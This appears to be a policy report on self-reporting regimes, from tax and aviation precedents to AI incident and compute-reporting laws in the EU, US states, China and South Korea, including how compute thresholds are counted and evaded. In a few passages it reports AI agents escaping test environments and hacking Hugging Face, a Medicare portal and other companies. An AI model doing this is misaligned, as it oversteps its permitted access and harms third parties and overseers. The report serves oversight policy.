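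In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby and colleagues (2019) traced at least 40 to 60% of the global increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. Stations in South Korea and Japan had recorded pulses of CFC-11 when the wind came from the Chinese mainland. By modelling the winds, the researchers estimated that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mostly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They could not locate the rest of the increase, partly because large areas of the world have no station downwind.

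China's government may not have known about the factories, in which case its reports were false but not dishonest. It tightened enforcement after the discovery, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level. Outside measurement corrected the record and helped to reduce the emissions, but the first publication came about six years after the increase began. Detection that slow would be useless for AI, because most frontier models are in service for less than six years.

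### What changes when a third party reports too

Tax authorities have the best evidence on whether independent data makes people report honestly, because they receive reports of some incomes from two sources and of others from only one. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment run with the Danish tax authority on more than 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of them. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen employees in the experiment.

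Danish tax auditors found almost no evasion on income that an employer, bank or other third party had also reported, but taxpayers had left out roughly 40% of the income that only they reported. Total evasion was small because third parties report most Danish income. Earlier audits and threatening letters led people to declare more of the income that only they reported, but had no effect on income that third parties also reported, where there was almost nothing to correct.

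Kleven and colleagues randomised the audits and letters but not the third-party reports, so the comparison between types of income is observational. People with a lot of self-reported income often run businesses and might be more inclined to cheat. But characteristics such as age, sex and marital status explained much less of the evasion than the kind of income did.

US figures show a similar pattern. In projections for tax year 2022, published in 2024, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) put the gap between the tax Americans owed and the tax they paid on time at $696 billion. Its estimates of misreporting depend heavily on how much it hears from others:

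| What the IRS receives from third parties | Typical income | Share misreported |
|---|---|---|
| Full reports, with tax withheld | Wages | 1% |
| Full reports, no tax withheld | Interest, dividends, pensions | 6% |
| Partial reports | Capital gains, partnership income | 15% |
| Little or nothing | Sole traders' profits, rents | 55% |

The 55% is the least certain of these figures because auditors miss some hidden income, and the IRS adds a statistical estimate of the amount they missed.

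Fines and audits alone cannot explain why wage reports are so accurate. Suppose a taxpayer can hide income on which $1 of tax is due, and the penalty on being caught is 20% of the tax. Hiding it pays on average unless the chance of detection, $p$, satisfies

$$p \times 1.20 \ge 1, \quad \text{so} \quad p \ge 83\%$$

The IRS audits well under 1% of individual returns. But employers also report wages to the IRS, and a computer compares their figures with the employees', so the chance of detecting a discrepancy is close to 100%. Employers also have little reason to help employees underreport, since they deduct wages from their own taxable profits.

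Checking one self-reported figure against third-party records can shift misreporting to figures that are harder to check. In *Dodging the Taxman*, Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) studied firms in Ecuador after the tax authority told them that their declared revenue was lower than third-party records showed. Firms that amended their returns raised their revenue to match the records, but they also raised their declared costs, which the authority could not check as easily, by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue. As a result, the authority got more accurate revenue figures but collected almost no extra tax.

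### Aviation's near misses

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they were allowed to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly cleared the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

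The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their errors to the agency that could take away their licences. The following year NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began receiving the reports instead. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports. Analysts remove identifying details, then alert airlines and regulators to hazards.

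If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it will generally waive the penalty for a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days. The waiver covers only unintentional violations, and it excludes accidents and crimes. FAA rules also bar the agency from using the reports as evidence, except in cases of accidents or crimes. The waiver is valuable to pilots because radar or an air traffic controller may have recorded the violation anyway.

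The system can't be credited with a measured fall in accidents, because flying became much safer over the same decades for many reasons and nobody ran a controlled comparison. NASA also warns against using the number of reports to estimate how often something happens, because reporting is voluntary. Reports about a runway could double because errors doubled, or because a well-attended safety meeting led more people to report. But the reports do explain how an error happened, which a radar trace rarely does.

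Self-reported data helps prevent accidents only if someone acts on it. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found that voluntary reports and FAA data going back to 2011 had shown repeated close encounters between helicopters and airliners there.

### Which of these conditions AI could meet

The best-supported difference between good and bad self-reports is whether there is a second source to check them against. There was one for Danish wages, Texas flares and CFC-11. In AI, second sources exist for the size of data centres and the amount of rented computing, but there are hardly any for how developers use their chips or for near misses.

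The experience of Texas and Ecuador suggests that, given that mixture, developers would report accurately on whatever outsiders could check and shift any dishonesty to the rest. A company that could no longer understate its total compute might describe part of a training run as small experiments or as work for customers. An authority that found every declared total accurate could then become more confident even though it was not much better informed.

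The source also needs interests separate from those of whoever it reports on. Employers report wages honestly partly because they gain nothing from their employees' tax evasion. A cloud provider that has invested billions of dollars in a developer is less neutral, and a developer that owns its data centres may have no comparable third party to report on it. Paying an outsider to check does not guarantee independence either, as the Indian state of Gujarat found when factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors.

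The reported quantity must also be measurable. Training compute is fairly easy to measure, although standard methods of calculating it can differ by a factor of two. Safety is much harder. A statement that a model poses acceptable risk is a judgement, more like the borrowing costs that banks falsely estimated for the LIBOR interest rate benchmark than an emissions reading from a chimney. A law could require developers to report their score on a prescribed test, but a correct score may still omit the most serious problems, just as methane figures calculated correctly by the official method leave out the malfunctions that matter most. A developer might also prepare a model specially for a test it knows is coming, as Volkswagen did with its cars for emissions tests.

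Penalties mattered less in these cases than one might expect. The IRS's fines do little to make people declare income that nobody else reports, and the Soviet government faced no fine. An AI law could easily adopt one lesson from the Chinese plants, which is to punish a false declaration more severely than the violation it conceals. The shared pool has no obvious equivalent of this penalty, because no court would fine a government for forwarding a false report.

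Lawmakers could copy the protection for candour by giving developers a neutral recipient and a limited waiver, but it would probably work less well for them than for pilots. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands of others. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a report describing an unusual failure in a very capable coding model might reveal which company wrote it, even with the name removed. Developers would also have less reason to want the waiver. Pilots report partly because someone else may already have seen the mistake, while a developer that has a near miss on its own servers can usually be confident that nobody else did.

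Confidential reports could still be useful for AI if their readers treated them as NASA does, as accounts of how things go wrong. If ten developers described how a model got around a restriction, their reports could help an eleventh prevent it, even if twenty others reported nothing. But a government could not use those ten reports to work out how often models get around restrictions, or which company has the worst record. For that it would need mandatory declarations and some way to check them. Developers would probably stop sending confidential reports if they expected them to be filed with those declarations.

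## National laws that compel AI developers to report

Company reports can inform states only if the law requires companies to disclose the right facts, and no country wrote its AI reporting law for an international monitoring system. The EU wanted to supervise products sold in its market. California, New York and Illinois wanted warning of possible catastrophes, and China wanted to control what chatbots tell the public.

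The table lists the main duties as of December 2026. New York's and Illinois' laws take effect on 1 January 2027, and the others already apply.

| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Contents | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Providers of general-purpose models | Training compute passes $10^{25}$ FLOP, or will do so | Estimated compute and method | Two weeks | European Commission |
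| EU AI Act, Articles 53 and 91 | Providers of general-purpose models, with some open-source exemptions | A request | Technical documentation and other information | Set in the request | European Commission's AI Office |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | A serious incident | Relevant information and corrective measures | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
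| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | Date, short description, why it qualifies, whether it involved internal use | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; urgent cases go to a suitable authority such as the police |
| California, SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Internal use of frontier models | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | Normally every three months | Office of Emergency Services |
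| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | Details of the incident | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Plans to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state | Identity, contact details, ownership | Before starting | Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | Details of the incident | 72 hours, or 24 in urgent cases | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
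| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Internal use of frontier models | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | Regularly | Emergency management agency |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Operators of very large AI systems | Training compute of at least $10^{26}$ FLOP, plus other criteria | Results of risk assessment and mitigation | Set by ministry rules | Ministry of Science and ICT |
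| China, generative AI rules | Providers of public services that could influence opinion | Launch of the service | Security assessment and details of the algorithm | Around launch | Cyberspace Administration of China |

A "provider" in the AI Act is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. California counts a company as a frontier developer once it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than $10^{26}$ FLOP. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million is a large frontier developer.

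### The EU's notice of a training run

The EU comes closest to requiring advance notice of a training run. Article 52 of the AI Act gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after a model reaches the compute threshold or "it becomes known" that it will. In the same notice, the provider can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite its size. The Commission must publish a list of models that pose systemic risk, and it can add a model that the provider did not report if it learns of the model another way.

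Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), developers should estimate a model's total compute before the main training run begins, because they plan large runs and reserve chips for them in advance. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks they have to notify the Commission start then. If it is below, they should keep tracking their compute and notify the Commission if the forecast changes. The notice should state the compute to two significant figures, such as $2.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, and describe how the developer calculated it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), the guidelines allow an error of up to 30%, so the figure is less precise than it looks.

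The guidelines are not binding, although the Commission says in its *General FAQ* that it will base its enforcement on them. According to the FAQ, a model that never goes on sale still counts as being on the market if the company uses it in a process that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that a developer uses only for its own research may never count, because the definition shown beside Article 55 on artificialintelligenceact.eu excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

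### When a developer knows

The Act does not say when it "becomes known" that a run will cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues identify six points at which a developer could be said to know, each with more certainty and less warning than the one before:

| Point | Usual timing | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Maximum compute available, approximate model size |
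| 2. Architectural design | 1–3 months before | Model design, amount of data, preliminary training plan |
| 3. Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Tested design, better compute estimates |
| 4. Resource commitment | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration, chips committed |
| 5. Start of training | Day 0 | Actual rate of compute use |
| 6. End of training | Usually 2–6 months after the start | Exact compute used |

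They choose the fourth point, when the developer has committed its chips but has not used most of the compute. Their study is inconsistent about how much warning this would give. The table gives two weeks or less before training, but the summary gives one to three weeks in one place and three to four in another. Developers publish little about their planning, so these figures are informed guesses.

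Even under this interpretation, the notice may arrive after training has started. A developer that commits its chips ten days before a run has until the fourth day of training to notify the Commission. Most of a two-to-six-month run would still remain, but it would be too late for an authority to object before the run began.

A developer might instead insist that it knew only when the model actually crossed $10^{25}$ FLOP. How much time it gains depends on its chips. Suppose that each H100 performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second in practice, about 40% of its maximum. A cluster of 100,000 would cross the threshold in

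$$t = \frac{10^{25}}{10^5 \times 4 \times 10^{14}} = 250{,}000 \text{ seconds},$$

or about three days. The notice would be due on day 17 instead of day 4, which is a modest delay. A developer with only 1,000 of these chips would take about 290 days to cross, so the same excuse would postpone its notice by more than nine months. The wording therefore matters most for smaller and slower developers, which are also harder to see from outside.

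The choice of what triggers the notice will matter more if developers stop training models in separate runs. Erben and colleagues point out that a developer may update a model continuously, or add a lot of compute to an existing one, without any obvious point at which it commits to the training. They suggest requiring notice when a developer decides to adopt a training plan that will exceed the threshold within a set period.

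Under the Commission's guidelines, developers report much less than the study recommends. Erben and colleagues would have the developer also declare the number and type of chips, how efficiently it expects to use them, the shortest and longest likely duration of the run, and the expected completion date. An official could then multiply these figures together to check the declared total. A Commission official who receives only a total and a description of the method can check whether the method is sensible, but has little to check the total against. Erben and colleagues would also require a second notice when training ends and a third when the model is final, whereas Article 52 requires only the first.

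### What the AI Office can ask for

The Commission can get more information on request. Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation of their models up to date, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, can request it. The documentation must include the compute used, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. National authorities can have the AI Office request it on their behalf. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

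Under Article 91, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of a request, specify the information it wants, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible for what they say.

The Commission can also request information outside the documentation, but generally only if it needs the information to assess whether the provider is complying with the Act. The only exception is when its scientific panel of independent experts requests the information for the panel's own tasks. This makes Article 91 awkward to use for monitoring. An official who wanted to know how many chips a developer owned, or what it planned to train next year, would have to explain which obligation the answer would help to check.

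If the answers are inadequate, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through a programming interface or to the source code. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks. The evidence would then not come only from the company's description, although the company would still provide the access. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes a further power to make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

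These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties did. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. According to the same page, providers use a secure platform called EU SEND to file notices of models with systemic risk, reports of serious incidents and, under the voluntary Code of Practice, safety frameworks and reports on individual models.

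The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU, found the requests more demanding than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. In EU competition cases a company may decline to answer a simple request, but under Article 91 an AI provider "shall supply" what the Commission asks for.

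The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models. These could help with completeness, because the Commission can designate a model that nobody notified only if it learns that the model exists. The AI Office may not have enough staff to follow up, however. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the EU have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose AI by 2030.

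The system's first serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and began an investigation. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month.

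It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the hack, because the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably does not cover it. Article 55's deadline, "without undue delay", is also vague, though the Code of Practice calls for its signatories to file a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. To make companies less reluctant to report, the Commission has published a reporting template and stated that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That statement does not prevent lawsuits over what a report reveals.

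### Three American states

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, an incident report has to contain only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model. A developer could meet these requirements without explaining what caused the incident or whether it had happened before.

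The law's other duty is more unusual because it extends to unreleased models. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* gives the interval as three months, though the law lets a developer set another reasonable schedule. The developer carries out the assessment and decides how to summarise it, so the state relies on the developer's account of its own assessment. The summary covers risk and need not include how much compute was used to train the model or when training ended.

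California exempts incident reports from its public records law. The state may share them with the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), which mentions no power to share them with other countries.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the act brings several definitions into line with California's law but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The act also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator, to administer it. According to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*, the office can accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's, if any are adopted.

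Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* describes a statement that identifies the company, its contact details and, if it is privately or closely held, its owners, rather than one that gives advance notice of training. An authority could use these statements to list the developers it should expect reports from, much as the test-ban organization has a list of stations, but it still wouldn't know how many reports to expect.

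Illinois' governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The Illinois Senate Democrats say developers will have to report incidents to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General within 72 hours, or within 24 hours in urgent cases. Large developers must also regularly send the agency summaries of their internal-use risk assessments, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). The law is the first in any state to require independent audits of frontier developers, though Wilson Sonsini notes that this requirement starts later than most of the law.

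From January 2027, a developer might have to report the same incident to four offices in three states. So far, the problem has been that incidents may not have to be reported at all. Fischer and Presta find that no known case of an AI agent breaking out of its restrictions has clearly met the states' definition of a critical safety incident.

### The missing federal rule

The United States briefly had a federal reporting requirement that was better suited to monitoring than any of these laws. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order requiring companies to tell the government about training runs above $10^{26}$ FLOP and very large computing clusters. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president collect information from industry.

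In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to turn this into a quarterly report. Companies would have had to declare any such run planned for the next six months. They would also have had to declare any cluster they had or planned to acquire that could perform more than $10^{20}$ operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100s running at full speed. The department could then have sent questions about training, security and safety tests, and companies would have had 30 days to answer.

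The proposal also addressed missing declarations. A company that had reported once would have had to confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing new to report. It could then have hidden a training run only by lying in writing, because an official would have noticed if it had filed nothing.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the department never finalised the rule. The rule would still have relied on the companies' own figures, and it would have covered only American companies. But it would have required them to report both planned training runs and total computing capacity, which no law now in force does.

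*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) finds no general US federal duty to disclose an AI model's dangerous behaviour if it has not yet caused concrete harm. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. State laws require notice when certain personal data leaks, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misleads consumers about safety. These rules may not cover a developer that discovers alarming behaviour during its own tests.

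Two cases illustrate how companies use that freedom. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that one of the company's agents had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and it sent the notice to a general public inbox. Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's tests, and did so only after a newspaper asked about it.

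The federal government has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks, and Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) treats the result as a licensing system in practice. Early access lets officials test a model themselves, which provides better evidence than a company's description, but it does not cover models that the company does not plan to release.

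In late September, six companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a White House accord that commits them to four layers of controls and audits. In October, President Trump announced a federal task force on AI, which demanded that same month that companies disclose incidents immediately. The demand did not create a statutory duty, and at the end of November Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required a company to report a breakout.

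None of the three main AI proposals in Congress had become law by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department that could have models evaluated and block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would reduce dependence on self-reporting more than the other two by placing government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would start only 18 months after it passed.

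### China and South Korea

China regulates the launch of AI services but pays little attention to the training that precedes it. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The authorities want to know where the training data came from and whether the model produces prohibited content. The rules set no compute threshold, and they exempt organizations that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China.

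China's deadlines for reporting cybersecurity incidents are much shorter than any in the American state laws. Since November 2025, most network operators have had four hours to report a serious incident, and operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour. These rules also apply to AI companies, but a model that misbehaved without causing a cybersecurity incident would not trigger them.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is closer to the EU's approach. A company whose system took at least $10^{26}$ FLOP to train, and meets further criteria on how advanced and risky it is, must assess and reduce the risks over the system's lifetime and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry would learn how a company manages the risks of a system it has already built, but not necessarily that the company has started building the next one.

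### What no law asks for

A large Californian developer might start a training run of $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in March 2027, finish in June, use the model to speed up its own research until October and then release it worldwide. If it intended from the start to sell the model in Europe, the Commission should receive an estimate of the compute by mid-March. New York would already have a record of the company's name and owners. Over the summer, California and Illinois would receive summaries of the risks of using the model internally. Most other governments would learn of the model from the release announcement in October, or from the Commission's public list if it appeared there first.

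If the developer never meant to release the model and used it only for research, the Commission might receive nothing. The two states would still get their summaries, but no authority would have a right to be told how much compute the developer had used for the model.

The most important fact missing in both cases is the company's total compute. Without it, an authority cannot tell whether the runs it knows about account for most of a developer's computing or only a small part. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, running at the 40% efficiency assumed above, performs about $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in 90 days. If its owner declares one run of $10^{26}$ FLOP, about two thirds of the quarter's computing is unexplained. The rest may have been used to answer customers' questions, run hundreds of small experiments or train a second frontier model.

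A useful declaration would therefore give the company's total capacity, including what it rents, and roughly how it divides that capacity among training, experiments and customers. Outsiders could check the total fairly easily. Companies could more easily misreport the division, but it would have to add up to the total.

International monitors would also want to know when each run starts and ends and where it takes place. The EU notice comes close to covering the timing, but the guidelines require neither a date nor a location. Near misses are another gap, because the incident laws mostly require reports only after harm has occurred or when there is imminent danger of it.

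Legislators could fill most of these gaps by drawing on existing proposals. The Commerce Department's abandoned proposal covered planned training runs and large clusters, and Erben and colleagues' list covers chips, efficiency and dates. The EU could add that list to its guidelines without amending the Act, though a provider might dispute that it had to comply. Requiring providers to report total compute would probably need new legislation, because Article 52 concerns one model at a time and Article 91 is tied to compliance.

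## Which training runs count as reportable

Many of these laws apply only when training uses more than a certain number of FLOP. Training compute suits lawmakers because it is a single figure that a developer can estimate before training starts. But the figure depends on how the developer counts and on what the law requires it to include, so two honest companies could disagree about whether the same model is reportable.

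| Threshold | Where | Effect of crossing it |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{23}$ FLOP | EU | The Commission will normally treat a model that generates language, images or video as general-purpose |
| $10^{25}$ FLOP | EU | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk |
| $10^{26}$ FLOP | California | The company becomes a frontier developer |
| $10^{26}$ FLOP | South Korea | The operator must report on risks, if the system also meets other criteria |
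| One third of the original model's compute | EU | A company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider itself |

### Two ways of counting

For a standard language model, a developer can estimate training compute from the design of the model:

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. For each token, the model uses about 2 FLOP per parameter to make a prediction, and the training software then uses about 4 more per parameter to compute how each parameter should change.

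A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would therefore take

$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 3.6 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}.$$

That is well above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but only about a third of California's threshold. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models $P$ counts only the active parameters. The formula leaves out some of the computation needed to process long texts, but this usually makes little difference. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP from the formula and $4.06 \times 10^{25}$ from a more detailed count.

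The other method is the hardware calculation described earlier, with each chip's actual speed split into its peak speed, $H$, and utilisation, $U$, the share of that peak that the chips achieve on average:

$$C = N \times t \times H \times U$$

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, each with a peak speed of about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, that cluster would take about 64 days to perform $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

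Erben and colleagues report that utilisation typically ranges from 20% to 60%, so an official who knew only the chips and the dates could estimate this run at anywhere from $1.8 \times 10^{25}$ to $5.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

Erben and colleagues want developers to report both estimates, because a large gap between them might reveal a mistake or a lie. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 models for which both were available. The researchers would combine the two by taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product. If one method gave $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and the other $1.2 \times 10^{25}$, the mean would be $9.8 \times 10^{24}$, just below the EU's threshold.

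The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) instead let the developer choose a method. In this example, the developer would owe a notice under one method but not the other. The guidelines also allow a 30% margin of error, so a developer that estimates $9.9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP in good faith owes no notice even if the true figure is $1.28 \times 10^{25}$.

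### What "cumulative" compute includes

The EU's threshold applies to the "cumulative" compute used for training, which covers more than one run. Developers usually begin with pre-training, a very large run on general data. They may then fine-tune the model on smaller, selected datasets, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's better attempts at tasks. They may also train it on synthetic data generated by other AI models or earlier versions of the same one.

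The European Commission tells developers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions. Erben and colleagues propose a narrower rule that counts a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state.

| Compute used for | Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
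| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Excluded if other models could use the data |
| Generating public synthetic data | Excluded | Excluded |
| Experiments that failed | Excluded | Excluded |
| Training a separate model to score answers | Excluded | Usually excluded |

Suppose a developer uses $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for pre-training, $10^{24}$ for reinforcement learning and $1.5 \times 10^{24}$ to generate reusable synthetic data. The Commission would count all three, a total of $1.05 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, and expect a notice. Erben and colleagues would leave out the synthetic data, which reduces the total to $9 \times 10^{24}$, so they would not expect one. They argue that reusable data is like any other dataset, and that an auditor would struggle to tell which model had generated it. But they acknowledge that the AI Act's preamble lists synthetic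 data generation among the activities to count, which favours the Commission's reading.

Counting discarded samples can greatly increase a training run's compute total. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, compared with 6 for training on it. If a model writes ten answers of similar length and the developer trains a model of the same size on the best one, generation takes 20 FLOP per parameter for every token kept. Including generation raises the total from 6 to 26 FLOP per parameter.

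Reinforcement learning can make this gap much wider. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, learned by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that it used about $5.4 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP to choose each move, but only about $10^{11}$ to learn from it. A law that counted only changes to parameters would have left out more than 99% of the compute. Both the Commission's rule and the study's would include the search for moves, because it generated the program's training data.

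Later stages of training used to be small enough to ignore. Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of fine-tuning Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, while the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training. The researchers would still let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of the total, unless the authority asks for it. This exemption would reduce paperwork, but it could also determine whether a model close to the threshold has to be reported.

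### When another company modifies the model

The Commission treats everything a developer does to its own model after pre-training begins as part of the same model, so further training adds to the original total. Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one third of the original training compute. For the model of $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP above, that threshold would be $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

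A company that modifies a model may not know how much compute went into training the original. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, it then uses one third of the relevant EU threshold as its cutoff. For a model with systemic risk, this is about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, much lower than the cutoff would be if the company knew the original had taken $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. A developer that keeps its training compute secret therefore makes the rule stricter for companies that build on its model.

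The one-third rule spares thousands of small developers from regulation, as the Commission intended. But it also lets a company add a great deal of training to someone else's model without becoming a provider.

### Four loopholes

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four techniques that can make a model more capable without taking it over a compute threshold. Its proposals for the United States concern President Biden's revoked executive order, but California uses the same threshold.

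**Fine-tuning.** The executive order did not say whether fine-tuning counted. A developer could have trained a model to just below the threshold and then continued training it under another name. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute. They derive this figure from research on how a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, falls as compute grows. They treat a 2% fall as the smallest improvement that researchers can distinguish from noise, and find the extra compute $x$ that would produce it:

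$$(1 + x)^{-0.15} = 0.98, \quad \text{so} \quad x \approx 14.4\%$$

Most fine-tuning uses less than 1% of the original compute, so this rule would exempt ordinary adaptations. It is weaker than the EU's rule for developers modifying their own models, which counts all fine-tuning, but stricter than the one-third rule for other companies. California's SB 53 also counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications that a developer makes to an earlier model.

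Distillation reuses an existing model by training a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", which is usually larger. Related techniques do the same in reinforcement learning. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reuse can cut the compute needed by up to a factor of ten. They suggest either regulating every student whose teacher was above the threshold, even if the developer never released the teacher, or lowering the threshold tenfold for reused models, which would reduce the EU's from $10^{25}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP.

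The Commission has since reversed its position and now excludes the compute used to train the teacher model. It can still designate a student model as posing systemic risk if it learns that the student's capabilities match those of the most advanced models. California handles an unreleased teacher better, because a company that trains one above the threshold becomes a frontier developer whether or not it sells the model.

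**Model expansion.** A developer can add untrained parameters to a trained model and continue training the larger version. In the experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, this saved 20% to 76% of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch. They would halve the threshold for expanded models, or cut it to a fifth to be cautious. The EU already adds the compute from both stages together, so its threshold misses only expanded models that total less than $10^{25}$ FLOP but perform like models above it.

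Inference is using a trained model to answer requests. A model can often give better answers by doing more computation for each one, for example by reasoning at length or trying several solutions. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than usual can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. They would convert the extra inference into an equivalent amount of training and add it to the total. A model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP that used a thousand times the normal compute per request would count as $10^{26}$ FLOP.

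This is the hardest of the four remedies to apply. Inference compute can vary from one request to the next, and customers may choose it themselves, so the same model could move above and below the threshold within a day. Erben and colleagues exclude inference after release from the count for a similar reason, which is that it happens downstream of the developer. Using more inference compute also makes every answer more expensive, which limits the loophole.

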